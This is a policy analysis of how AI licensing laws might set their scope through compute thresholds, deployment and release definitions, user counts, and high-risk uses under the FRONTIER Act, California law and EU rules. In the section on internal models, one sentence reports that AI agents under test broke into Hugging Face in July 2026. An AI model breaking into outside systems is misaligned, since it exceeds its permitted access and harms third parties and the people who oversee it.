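Even if everyone counted compute the same way, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would suit a licensing law only if most dangerous models were above it and most harmless ones below. People disagree about whether the threshold separates the two groups well enough initially, and how quickly it gets worse at doing so as developers learn to do more with each operation.

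### Compute as a first filter

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that compute is currently the best measure for deciding which general-purpose models deserve a closer look. More compute tends to make a model more capable, and more capable models can do more harm, both because criminals can misuse them and because more people rely on them. A developer can estimate its compute before training, and the company that rents out the chips can confirm the figure. A developer that uses less compute to stay under the threshold will usually end up with a weaker model. Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold leaves out universities and most startups.

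The link between compute and capability rests on scaling laws. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a 2025 law journal article by Pistillo and others, reports that a model's error falls fairly smoothly as developers add compute, data and parameters. Its ability to do a particular task is less predictable. Early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, then performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 operations. Some researchers think such jumps come from the scoring, because a test that accepts only exact answers hides gradual improvement. Pistillo and others reply that exact success is often what matters, as when a self-driving car has to avoid a crash. Much the same is true of a cyberattack. So a legislature can't work out from even a reliable scaling law how much compute it takes to make a model dangerous.

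For this reason, Heim and Koessler would use compute only as an initial filter. A developer above the threshold would have to notify the government and test its model, and the safeguards required would depend largely on the test results. They accept precautions based on compute alone if the developer can drop them once they prove unnecessary.

Covering harmless models is a greater burden under a licensing law than under a reporting law, though an agency could reduce that burden by clearing them quickly. It has no similar remedy for a dangerous model below the threshold, because the developer never applies for a license. Legislators who use compute as a filter for licensing therefore have a reason to set the threshold low and make the first stage of review quick.

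### Hooker's objection

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) concludes that the thresholds then in use were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". No government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 over some other number. Some known harms, such as producing toxic text and leaking memorized personal data, grow with a model's size but appear in models far below either threshold. Hooker also argues that size has become a poor guide to performance. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B on a public leaderboard, and Aya 23 8B outperformed BLOOM, which has about twenty times as many parameters.

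The leaderboard evidence is weaker than it looks because it compares parameters, and a small model trained on a lot of text can use more compute than its size suggests. None of these models is on the list of models above 10^25 FLOP compiled by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI. The comparisons are therefore better evidence that the correlation is loose among smaller models than that it fails near the legal thresholds. Heim and Koessler also object that Hooker neglects the limited role they give compute, which is to select models for scrutiny. But they don't really answer her point about the numbers, and they concede that the risk that comes with any given amount of compute is highly uncertain.

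Later evidence from the largest developers supports Hooker more strongly. According to a September 2025 article listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. The article predicted that GPT-6 would use more, so the reversal may be brief, but it shows that a company's newest flagship model need not be the one it trained with the most compute.

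Many developers don't publish their compute, and for several important models Epoch AI estimates it from benchmark scores, with an average error of a factor of 2.2. Nobody can use those estimates to show that compute predicts benchmark scores, because Epoch AI assumed that relationship when making them.

### Better algorithms

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce limits on chips, calls algorithmic progress the most widely discussed structural threat to governing AI through compute. Researchers keep finding training methods, model designs and ways of choosing data that give the same capability with fewer operations. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of the rate. Epoch AI finds that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, a 2.8-fold saving each year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief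 executive, guessed about fourfold in 2025, and a study of open models found about threefold.

Suppose a model is just dangerous enough to need a license, and training it today takes 10^26 operations. The table shows how much compute a developer would need for the same capability later if efficiency improves threefold or sixfold a year.

| Time from now | Compute needed, threefold a year | Compute needed, sixfold a year |
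|---|---|---|
| One year | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| Two years | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| Three years | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

At the threefold rate, the compute needed to train the dangerous model would also fall below the EU's 10^25 threshold after about 25 months, and at the sixfold rate after about 15. By the third year, at the threefold rate, training it would take about as much compute as DeepSeek used for V3. The cost would fall faster than the compute, because chips are improving too. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the gain in chip performance per dollar at 49 percent a year. If both trends held for three years, a training run that now costs $100 million in chip time would cost about $1.1 million at the threefold rate.

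Three years from now, a model trained with the threshold amount of 10^26 operations would be as capable as one trained with 2.7 × 10^27 operations today, or 2.2 × 10^28 at the sixfold rate. The threshold would then miss models as dangerous as those it once covered, and the models it did cover would be far more capable than its drafters had in mind.

The rates are in dispute. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year from 2023 to 2025. It looks at the models that reached a given capability with less compute than any before them, and it includes gains from post-training. Some of those models may have learned from the outputs of stronger ones, so the figure probably mixes better algorithms with distillation. That may not matter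 much to a regulator, since the model is just as capable either way.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give a reason to expect slower erosion. An earlier study had estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5-fold a year. They tested the main innovations at small scale and surveyed the rest, and could account for less than a hundredfold gain, which is at most about 1.5-fold a year. A summary of the work, *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, attributes most of the gains to innovations that save more as training runs get larger. If so, a large developer would still get the full gain, but a small laboratory would benefit much less than the headline rate implies, and dividing 10^26 by 27 understates the compute that laboratory would need to match an earlier frontier model.

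One response is to use "effective compute", which adjusts a model's operation count for the efficiency of its algorithms. Heim and Koessler consider it a better proxy for risk but much harder to measure. Estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency improves differ so much that the choice between them could determine whether a model needed a license. After two years, the correction would be ninefold if efficiency tripled each year and 256-fold if it grew sixteenfold each year.

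### Computation at run time

Training compute also doesn't measure how long a model will work on each problem. Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and they generally do better when allowed more steps. Epoch AI reports that the best score on its capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning model in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. That eight-point annual difference is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Reasoning models also get extra training, so the whole difference can't be attributed to run-time compute.

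*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that inference scaling could make compute thresholds unworkable, because a developer could give a model below the threshold enough extra computation at inference to match models above it. The paper adds that extra computation stops helping beyond some point unless researchers find a way to use it, and that someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times the usual amount would probably waste most of it. But that point changes, and in one set of results the paper reproduces, performance was still rising after a ten-thousandfold increase.

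Cost is another limit, but it is falling. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 finding that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. An amplified model might still be too expensive for a scammer who wants to send a million messages but affordable for someone who needs one working cyberattack.

The paper rejects adding run-time compute to the total and tentatively suggests a second, lower training threshold for systems that use a lot of computation at run time. The second threshold would match the danger better, but whether a developer needs a license would still depend on what its customers do.

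### Small models that learn from large ones

Distillation weakens the correlation between training compute and capability because the teacher's developer uses most of the compute, while the student's developer gets much of the benefit. The law firm Fenwick points out in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* that a student could be nearly as capable as its teacher while its own training stayed under 10^25 FLOP.

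It is harder to establish how much this happens in practice. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and asks whether companies like these can keep up through distillation and talent. Some seem to be staying fairly close. Epoch AI found that from January 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. These companies may be using distillation, better algorithms of their own, or more compute than outsiders think. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* raises the same uncertainty about DeepSeek, which seemed to catch up with OpenAI's o1 within months on less training compute.

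The four-month gap matters to what may be the best defense of a high threshold. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* argues that even if dangerous capabilities later require much less compute, somebody usually reaches them first with a very large training run. A rule that covers that developer gives everyone else time to study the danger and prepare defenses before the capability spreads. On this view, the law can tolerate missing a later model that matches the capability with less compute, because it already covered the first one.

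This argument is reasonable when copies take years. It is much weaker when they take four months, since few hospitals or power companies can replace vulnerable software that quickly. It also depends on the first dangerous model being a large one, which GPT-5 makes a little less certain. But despite the erosion, a compute threshold can still make sure that the government knows about the biggest training runs before anyone sees the results.

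### How many models will pass the threshold

A fixed threshold covers more models every year because developers keep using more compute. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts the number of models from a projection that the world's total AI compute will grow about 4.1-fold a year. Kumar and Manning assume that 40 percent of this compute goes to training released models until 2026 and 30 percent after that. They divide the training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, when roughly 90 percent went to models within a factor of ten of the year's largest. The table gives their median forecasts, with the range they consider 90 percent likely for 2028.

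| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | Range for 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total models above 10^25 FLOP | 45 | 77 | 117 | 165 | 103–306 |
| Total models above 10^26 FLOP | 7 | 24 | 47 | 81 | 45–148 |
| New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest | 14 | 15 | 16 | 15 | 7–35 |

The first two rows are running totals and the last counts only each year's releases, so the contrast is smaller than it seems. In 2028 the 10^26 threshold would add 34 models and the relative threshold would add 15. A licensing agency would care mostly about these yearly figures, because they are closer to the number of applications it would have to review.

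As of mid-2025, Epoch AI had counted 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP and two above 10^26, and it could not rule out another 22 for the lower threshold. Kumar and Manning's median forecasts for the lower threshold were 23 models at the end of 2024 and 45 at the end of 2025, which would put the middle of the year at about 33. This isn't a demanding test, because Epoch AI had already counted about 30 when Kumar and Manning published. They also say their forecasting model reproduces the figures for 2020 to 2023, but this is weak evidence too, because they fitted it to data from those years.

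For the higher threshold, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reached a similar result by another method, projecting about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with scenarios ranging from about 10 to 80, and over 200 by 2030. Both forecasts count models rather than developers, and a particular law could cover more or fewer models than they count. American and European rules might exclude models released only in China and include companies that modify someone else's model, two cases that Kumar and Manning mention. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model because they share a base, but a law that licensed each release would count them as two.

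The number of models above the threshold can grow even if the threshold still fits well. If a model trained with 10^26 operations is dangerous in 2025, a hundred such models in 2029 may all be dangerous too. The agency will need more staff as the number grows, but whether it should also raise the threshold depends on how dangerous those models turn out to be, which can't be determined from their training compute.

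### Thresholds that move with the frontier

Relative thresholds keep the agency's workload steadier. Kumar and Manning describe one that officials would reset every three months. It would cover any model trained during that period with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest model that existed at the start. Hooker prefers a threshold set at a percentile of the models released each year, and would combine it with several measures of performance in a risk index.

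A relative threshold identifies the developers near the frontier, who aren't always the same as those with dangerous models. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 4.6 × 10^26 operations to train Grok-3, released in February 2025. A threshold set at a tenth of that would be 4.6 × 10^25. If the largest run grew fivefold a year, the threshold would be about 5.8 × 10^27 by early 2028. A developer could then train a model with 10^27 operations, over twice as many as Grok-3, and with much better algorithms, without needing a license. That exemption is sensible if society's defenses have improved as fast as the models, but it is a mistake if the danger is something like help with a biological weapon, which doesn't become safer because another company has a larger model.

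Relative thresholds also give developers less warning. The threshold depends on a competitor's training run, which the competitor may keep secret, so officials would have to collect the figures, publish a threshold before each period began, and apply it only to runs that had not yet started. Even then, a single company could exempt its rivals by training a model more than ten times as large as theirs. Hooker's percentile could also leave developers without warning. If it depends on models released in the same year, developers wouldn't know the cutoff until the end of the year, and the release of many small models would lower it even if the large ones stayed the same.

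### Who may change the number

Legislatures have mostly preferred a fixed threshold that officials can revise. Heim and Koessler explain why it might need to move in either direction. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it. Officials would have reason to raise it if they learned that the models above it are fairly harmless, or if cheaper chips brought many small companies within its scope. The right level also depends on how many people want to misuse AI and how well institutions can cope when they try.

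The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Obernolte introduced in July, defines a frontier model with a threshold of 10^26 operations and sets further thresholds for a developer's revenue and spending. It would license the outside organizations that assess the largest developers, not the developers themselves. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise any of these thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. At least every two years, the Under Secretary would have to decide whether an increase was warranted and publish the reasons.

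The bill would let the Under Secretary raise the thresholds but not lower them, even though the standard for setting them could support a change in either direction. The Under Secretary must choose the level "best calculated" to cover the models and developers "whose activities present catastrophic risk" and to leave out the others. One factor to consider is advances in the efficiency of algorithms, which are mostly a reason to lower the compute threshold. But if the Under Secretary found in 2029 that models trained with 4 × 10^24 operations could give serious help to someone building a biological weapon, the bill would not allow a lower threshold to cover them. The Under Secretary could only refuse to raise the threshold and ask Congress to change the law.

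The efficiency trends suggest that the bill's one-way power would leave the more dangerous error, covering too few companies, uncorrected. The power does have advantages: an agency could not extend its reach without Congress, and a developer would know the strictest threshold it might face under the existing law. That certainty is valuable to a company planning a gigawatt-scale data center, which Epoch AI says takes about two years to build. The drafters may also have expected that most mistakes would involve covering too many companies.

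Kumar and Manning note that the EU can both widen and narrow its scope. Fenwick adds that officials can use benchmarks and other technical tools to classify a model below the threshold, which could bring a strong distilled model into scope. Of the three regimes, the EU's therefore has the best chance of still covering dangerous models as they come to need less compute. But a developer that trains a small, capable model can be less sure of avoiding regulation.

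California's transparency act falls between the two. It requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definition of a frontier model every year, starting by January 2027, and to recommend changes to the legislature. The department can recommend raising or lowering the threshold but can't change it, so developers get the long notice that comes with passing a bill. But if the legislature took a year to act on a recommendation, the threshold it adopted would, at a threefold annual rate, already be three times too high.

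The FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute in specified ways to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. That makes a standard like "present catastrophic risk" less vague than "affected with a public interest", but officials could still disagree about which models meet it. They could disagree even more about where to set the compute threshold, since no single total will separate the dangerous models from the rest, and the bill doesn't specify whether missing a dangerous model is worse than covering one that isn't. One Under Secretary might keep 10^26 because a few models just above it are dangerous, while another might choose 10^27 because most of them are not.

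But a developer only has to compare its compute with the threshold in force, not apply the standard itself. Munn & Scott had to predict how judges would view grain elevators, whereas a developer under this bill would only have to read a regulation. An increase in the threshold could not take effect until at least 180 days after the final rule was published, and it would apply only to obligations arising after it took effect. For a training run that is about to start, the threshold therefore passes the agreement and foresight checks as well as it would if it could not be revised.

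A license law that allowed the threshold to be lowered would need to give developers stronger protection, because 180 days' notice would not cover a longer training run and a company might already have bought the chips. A lower threshold should therefore apply only to runs that have not yet begun, and the law should state separately whether finished models need a license for release. Developers would then know which threshold applied before each run, though not several years ahead. The drawback is that for at least six months after officials recognized a danger, anyone could start a training run under the old threshold, and six months is already longer than the average lag between closed and open models.

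## Deployment criteria: release, number of users and type of use

Instead of counting the operations used to train a model, a legislature could base licensing on what the developer does with the finished model. Laws and proposals of this kind often use the word "deployment", which can mean releasing a model to others, reaching a certain number of users, or putting the model to a particular use. Suppose a startup gives five hospitals a model that helps decide which emergency patients to treat first. The startup has released the model for a sensitive use but has hardly any users, while a chatbot that helps 60 million people write birthday messages has many users and no sensitive use. A law that requires a license to "deploy" a model therefore needs to specify which meaning it uses.

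### What counts as release

The FRONTIER Act requires a frontier developer to publish a safety report before or when it deploys a new model. The text before the U.S. House of Representatives defines "deploy" as making a model available in interstate or foreign commerce to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Access given primarily for developing or evaluating the model does not count. California's definition, as the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces it, is nearly identical but does not mention commerce.

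The EU's AI Act uses an older term from product law, "placing on the market", which means making a model available on the EU market for the first time. A developer makes a model available by supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not it charges. The table applies the American and European definitions to four common situations.

| Situation | "Deploy" (FRONTIER Act and California) | "Placing on the market" (EU) |
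|---|---|---|
| Limited preview for selected customers | Yes, unless its primary purpose is development or evaluation | Probably, if some of the customers are in the EU |
| Publishing the weights | Yes | Yes, if part of a commercial activity, even for free |
| Access for outside safety testers | No | Generally no, because the Act excludes testing before a model reaches the market |
| Use by the developer's own staff | No | Not for purely internal processes, with exceptions |

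Publishing a model's weights is clearly deployment, because anyone can then copy and modify the model. Giving testers access only for safety testing is almost as clearly not deployment. A limited preview is much harder to classify. Suppose a developer gives 200 companies free access for two months and asks for weekly comments, and the companies use the model to write software that they sell. The developer may mainly want the comments, while the companies mainly want the software. The American definitions depend on the "primary purpose" of the access but don't specify whose purpose matters.

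Misclassifying a preview under a disclosure law delays a report by a few weeks, but under a licensing law a developer could run a long commercial preview without a license by calling it an evaluation. A drafter could prevent this by limiting how many outsiders may take part in an evaluation and for how long, or by excluding anyone who uses the model in paid work. These limits would be somewhat arbitrary, but a developer could tell before inviting anyone whether a preview needed a license.

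Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that deploys a model under confidentiality obligations for reasons of security or national security can delay publishing the report, as long as it gives the report to the government by the time the deployment begins. The release still counts as a deployment. This seems a sensible model for a licensing law, which could keep an application secret without exempting the developer from applying.

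Developers often release a model in stages, which creates another difficulty. A company might sell online access in March and publish the weights in September. Under EU law the model reaches the market only once, so a license tied to that event would not require a new decision in September. The FRONTIER Act would require a new report after a "substantial modification". Its examples include releasing weights, letting customers fine-tune the model and adding a feature, if the change calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Officials would have 180 days after enactment to write criteria for such changes. Regardless of those criteria, a licensing law should probably treat the release of weights as a separate event, because a developer can shut down an online service but can't recall copies of a model.

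Release does well on foresight because the developer chooses when it happens, but less well on stability. The bill and the California law both define an "affiliate" as a company under common control with another, but neither specifies whether an affiliate is a "third party". A developer could therefore give its model to a sister company and argue that it had not deployed it. It could also keep the model and sell only its output. If customers send in their receipts and get back a finished tax return, it is debatable whether the developer has made the model available to them "for use".

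### Models that stay inside the company

Release is a poor criterion when a model does harm before it leaves the company, as in July 2026, when OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face. Neither American definition treats testing or use by a company's own staff as deployment.

The EU's AI Act is less clear. One of its recitals exempts a model from the Act's duties on models if its developer uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others, and if that use does not affect people's rights. The company that sells finished tax returns would have trouble meeting the first condition. A company whose model only writes internal software might meet it, although someone would have to decide when that software becomes essential to what the company sells.

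Supporters of a release test can reply that a law can combine it with duties on internal use, as the FRONTIER Act does. The act would require large frontier developers to explain how they decide whether to deploy a model and whether to use it internally. They would also have to send the government a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. California's act requires a similar summary. The licensed outside organizations that assess the safety of the very largest developers would also have to examine internal use.

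The bill also requires any frontier developer to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one occurred. California counts a loss of control over a model as such an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The FRONTIER Act has no such condition, so it would cover a loss of control that damaged only computers.

This reply is good for disclosure laws but weaker for licensing. A developer could finish training a model in January, use it internally for weeks and send its summary in April, too late for officials to prevent any harm the model did in the meantime.

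A law could instead require a license before internal use, but drafters would have to define when internal use begins, because engineers run a model repeatedly while training it. Internal use could begin when staff first use the model for work other than building or evaluating it. The company could recognize this point fairly easily, but this definition would leave out testing, when the model may already be able to write code and reach other computers. Alternatively, internal use could begin when the model can first act outside an isolated test environment. This point is more closely tied to the danger, but a company may wrongly believe that its test environment is isolated.

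Under a simpler provision of the FRONTIER Act, a large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid a fee. The penalty is $10,000 a day. This is a registration requirement, because officials have no power under the provision to refuse a complete statement. It applies from the start of development, so nobody has to decide whether a preview was a release or an experiment. Its scope depends on the developer's size and the model's training compute, not on the definition of "deploy".

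### Forty-five million monthly users

A law can also impose duties only once a service has many users. The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online services such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines, puts its strictest duties on those with at least 45 million average monthly active recipients in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Once the European Commission has designated a service as passing this threshold, the provider doesn't need a license to keep operating, but it must assess risks such as the spread of illegal content and harm to minors, take steps to reduce them, and pay for independent audits.

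The threshold of 45 million users is a specific number, like the compute threshold of 10^26 operations, but several companies have disputed who counts as a user. The table gives the figures for two services whose user counts were disputed and two that the Commission designated based on the numbers they reported.

| Service | Provider's figure | Commission's figure | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
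| Zalando | About 30 million | Over 83 million | Whether to count everyone who might have seen other sellers' products |
| Stripchat | About 31 million, later 37 million | About 62 million | Whether to subtract visitors who left after one page |
| ChatGPT search | About 159.1 million | Relied on the provider's figure | None |
| Roblox | About 46.6 million | Relied on the provider's figure | None |

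Zalando is an online fashion shop that sells its own stock and lets other companies sell on its site. Only those companies' sales make it an "online platform" under the Act, because a platform stores and spreads information provided by others. Zalando therefore claimed about 30 million users, an estimate based on the value of those sales. The Commission counted all of the site's visitors, more than 83 million.

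The General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, ruled for the Commission in September 2025. *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal against the designation* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, explains that the relevant users were those exposed to information from other sellers, whether or not they bought anything. When Zalando and another company sold the same product, it appeared on a single page, and shoppers learned who the seller was only after choosing a size. Zalando couldn't show which visitors had seen other sellers' information, so the Commission could treat them all as having seen it. The court also rejected Zalando's argument that the rules were too uncertain.

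The judgment makes the test easier to apply when records are poor, because the Commission may count all of a company's users if the company can't separate them. But the rule probably overcounts, and a company could change the result by redesigning its product pages. Zalando appealed in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Zalando filed appeal before Court of Justice of the European Union*. It planned to challenge what it called a "severely flawed definition" for counting users, as Brandstätter (2025) reported in *Zalando to argue EU court used 'flawed definition' in DSA ruling*.

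Technius, which operates the pornography site Stripchat, disputed the Commission's count of the site's users. It estimated the number of separate visitors, then subtracted 49 percent for people who had looked at one page and left, which gave about 31 million. The Commission refused to subtract those visitors because it thought the original figure already excluded most of them, and arrived at about 62 million. It designated the site on December 20, 2023, according to the court's notice of the case, *Technius v Commission* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2024). In August 2024 Technius recalculated the figure for the same period and got about 37 million.

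The General Court upheld the designation on October 14, 2026. According to Legal 500's *European General Court Addresses User Calculations Under The Digital Services Act* (2026), the court held that the Commission could reject the subtraction if it gave adequate reasons, and didn't have to work out a better one itself. The later figure of 37 million made no difference, because the court judged the decision on the data available when the Commission made it. The Commission had already revoked the designation in 2025 (Brandstätter, *Stripchat urges EU court to annul 2023 DSA designation*, 2025).

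No official method for counting users existed when the Commission designated Stripchat, or when the court ruled almost three years later. The Act allows the Commission to adopt one but doesn't require it. The court held that this did not breach legal certainty, because a rule need not remove every doubt about its meaning and providers could choose a reliable method that suited their service. That may be right under EU constitutional law, but a rule that meets this standard can still be too uncertain for a licensing regime, in which a company has to decide on its own whether to apply. Technius's own two user figures were both below the threshold, while the official one was well above it.

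### The supervisory-fee judgments

Designated companies pay the Commission an annual fee that depends partly on their number of users. For the 2023 fees, the Commission took data from two analytics firms, Sensor Tower and Similarweb, and applied one method to every service. It did not rely on the companies' own figures because the companies had used different methods and some had claimed confidentiality. Meta and TikTok each challenged the result.

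In September 2025, the General Court of the European Union ruled against the Commission on narrow grounds in *TikTok Technology v Commission*. The court accepted that the Commission could use a common method and outside data to estimate user numbers, but held that it should not have attached the method to individual fee decisions. Because the method was an essential part of the fee, it belonged in a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. The Commission must consult national experts on such an act, and the European Parliament and the Council can object to it. The Commission argued that it would then have to update the legislation every year as ways of estimating users improved, but this did not persuade the court.

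The Meta judgment reached the same result. The court annulled the decisions but kept them in effect for up to 12 months after the judgments became final, because it found no error in the companies' obligation to pay, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *the General Court annuls the Commission's decisions setting the supervisory fee* (2025). In March 2026 the EU published notices of new fee challenges by Meta, Google, Amazon, TikTok and Stripchat, partly over user metrics, according to MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026).

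The Commission needs a legislated method for calculating a fee but not for deciding who falls under the strictest rules, because the Act provides that it "shall" lay down a detailed method for fees but "may" lay one down for designation. However, the General Court also held that the number of active recipients must have the same meaning throughout the Act. If the Commission adopts a counting method for fees, it will therefore have difficulty justifying a different one for designation. A licensing statute that relied on user numbers could avoid most of this litigation by setting out the method itself, including how to treat people with several devices and visitors who leave immediately.

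### ChatGPT's search function

In October 2025 OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had averaged 120.4 million monthly users in the EU. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) said that this clearly met the user threshold, and that the real question was whether a service that composes answers rather than only returning links is an "online search engine". It argued that the Commission should look at what the service does.

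The Commission took ten months to decide, and on August 31, 2026, it designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, the first AI chatbot in that category. *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* (Business Standard) quotes the Commission's reasoning that ChatGPT responds to prompts partly by searching the web and is therefore a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine. By then OpenAI was reporting about 159.1 million monthly users of the search function, according to *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* (Search Engine Journal). The additional duties apply from January 2027, about fifteen months after OpenAI first reported a user figure far above the threshold.

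It is still unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers, since many conversations involve no web search. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, reads the decision as covering the part of the service that retrieves information but not the part that chats. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, say the decision does not appear to separate the two functions. They argue that OpenAI may have to assess the chat function anyway as a "related system", though they expect the Commission will have to settle many such questions through its supervision.

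The way a company packages a model can also change its legal category. In Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*, a Commission source said the conclusion would have been different if ChatGPT had been part of a social network, as xAI's Grok is. The same model could therefore fall under different rules, or have its users counted differently, depending on which product contains it. Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* draws the more optimistic lesson that the Commission looks at what a service does rather than what its owner calls it. That helps with stability, since OpenAI couldn't avoid the category just by avoiding the words "search engine", although removing web search might have worked.

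### User counts as a test for a license

The European cases concern services, but a frontier license would apply to models or their developers, and thousands of services can use one model. A developer that sells access only to other companies may have a few hundred customers, whose products reach 100 million people. A law could require those customers to report their users, but many people would appear in several reports, and the duplicates would be hard to remove. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't count the model's users. AI agents also make user counts less informative, because one customer might run ten thousand agents.

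Timing is also a problem, because a service can cross a user threshold without its owner doing anything new, and the owner may learn this only when compiling the month's figures. If permission were required in advance, companies would therefore have to apply at a lower threshold, say 30 million users, and be allowed to keep operating while the agency decides. A refusal would then force the company to turn away users who already depended on the service. Timing matters less under the Digital Services Act, because a designated service stays open and the Commission can end the designation after the service has spent a year below the threshold.

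Illegal content, addictive design and distorted election news, which the Digital Services Act addresses, do more damage when they reach more people, so a test based on user numbers suits them well. User numbers are a poor guide to whether a model could help someone build a weapon or attack a power grid, since one user may be enough. The AI Act makes the number of a model's business users only one of several grounds on which officials may designate it.

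### High-risk uses and intended purpose

The AI Act also has rules that depend on what a system is for. Annex III lists areas in which uses can be "high-risk", including recruitment, credit scoring, life and health insurance, education, biometrics, critical infrastructure, law enforcement, migration and the courts. AI is also high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as lifts, toys and medical devices, or is itself such a product. Providers of high-risk systems must meet requirements, including for data quality, documentation and human oversight. For most Annex III uses, providers certify their own compliance, so the rules do not generally amount to licensing, although some products need approval from an outside body.

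An amending law that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed these EU rules. They now apply to the uses in Annex III from December 2, 2027, instead of August 2026, and to products from August 2, 2028, instead of August 2027, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). A system that reaches the market before the relevant date generally stays outside the rules unless its design later changes significantly. Providers therefore have a reason to launch early, and officials will have to decide which updates are significant. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if they launched earlier.

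Under Article 6(3), a system with a listed use is not high-risk if it doesn't pose a significant risk of harm, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares for an assessment that somebody else will make. Software that converts job applications into a common format would probably qualify for this exemption, but software that scores the applicants would not, partly because the exemption never applies to profiling, the automated evaluation of people's personal characteristics. A provider that relies on the exemption must record its reasons before release and register the system.

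Many cases fall in between. A tool that summarizes each application in a paragraph looks like preparation, but it also determines what the recruiter reads, so officials could easily disagree about whether it influences the result enough to matter. The Commission's draft guidelines state that a human decision-maker does not by itself stop a system from being high-risk, but the Commission had not adopted the final version as of November 20, 2026. The registration requirement at least lets officials find providers that have exempted themselves, which many self-applied scope tests don't do.

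Most of these rules depend on a system's "intended purpose", which the Act defines as the use the provider intends, as stated in its instructions, advertising, sales material and technical documentation. The concept comes from product regulation, where it usually works well. The maker of a hearing aid knows what it is for, and an inspector can find out from the leaflet. If a customer uses it for something else, the maker's duties don't change.

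The concept is hard to apply to a general-purpose model because its developer sells it for almost any use. Suppose a personnel manager pastes fifty applications into a chatbot and asks for the best five. The chatbot is doing something very close to a listed high-risk use, but its developer may never have mentioned recruitment. Nearly every chatbot is a high-risk system if "general purpose" includes every use that customers might find, but counting only the uses that the developer names would let a developer avoid the rules by not naming any.

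Under the draft guidelines for the EU AI Act, a developer can't avoid the high-risk rules by forbidding recruitment uses in its terms if the product's presentation and marketing promote them. This leaves open the case of a developer that says nothing about recruitment. In some of these cases, the Act transfers the provider's duties to a company that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk. An employer that uses a general-purpose model for recruitment could then be responsible for documenting a model that it did not build and can't inspect. The 2026 amendments partly address this by specifying what information, technical access and help the original provider must give the new one.

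One ban in the AI Act does not depend on what the provider intended. From December 2, 2026, the Act prohibits systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban can cover a provider that never designed its system for this, if such output is reasonably foreseeable, users can reproduce it without significant technical changes, and the system lacks adequate safeguards. This standard fits image generators much better than intended purpose does, and it works in the ban because the prohibited output is specific and a developer can test for it. It would be a poor scope test for licensing general-purpose models, because a developer can foresee far too many uses.

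### The case for regulating use

Some companies and researchers think governments should regulate uses like these, not the development of models. At the May 2023 Senate hearing where Altman suggested licensing, Christina Montgomery of IBM asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. In 2024 Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and investor, compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb. He thought it made little sense to hold the motor's maker responsible for the bomb.

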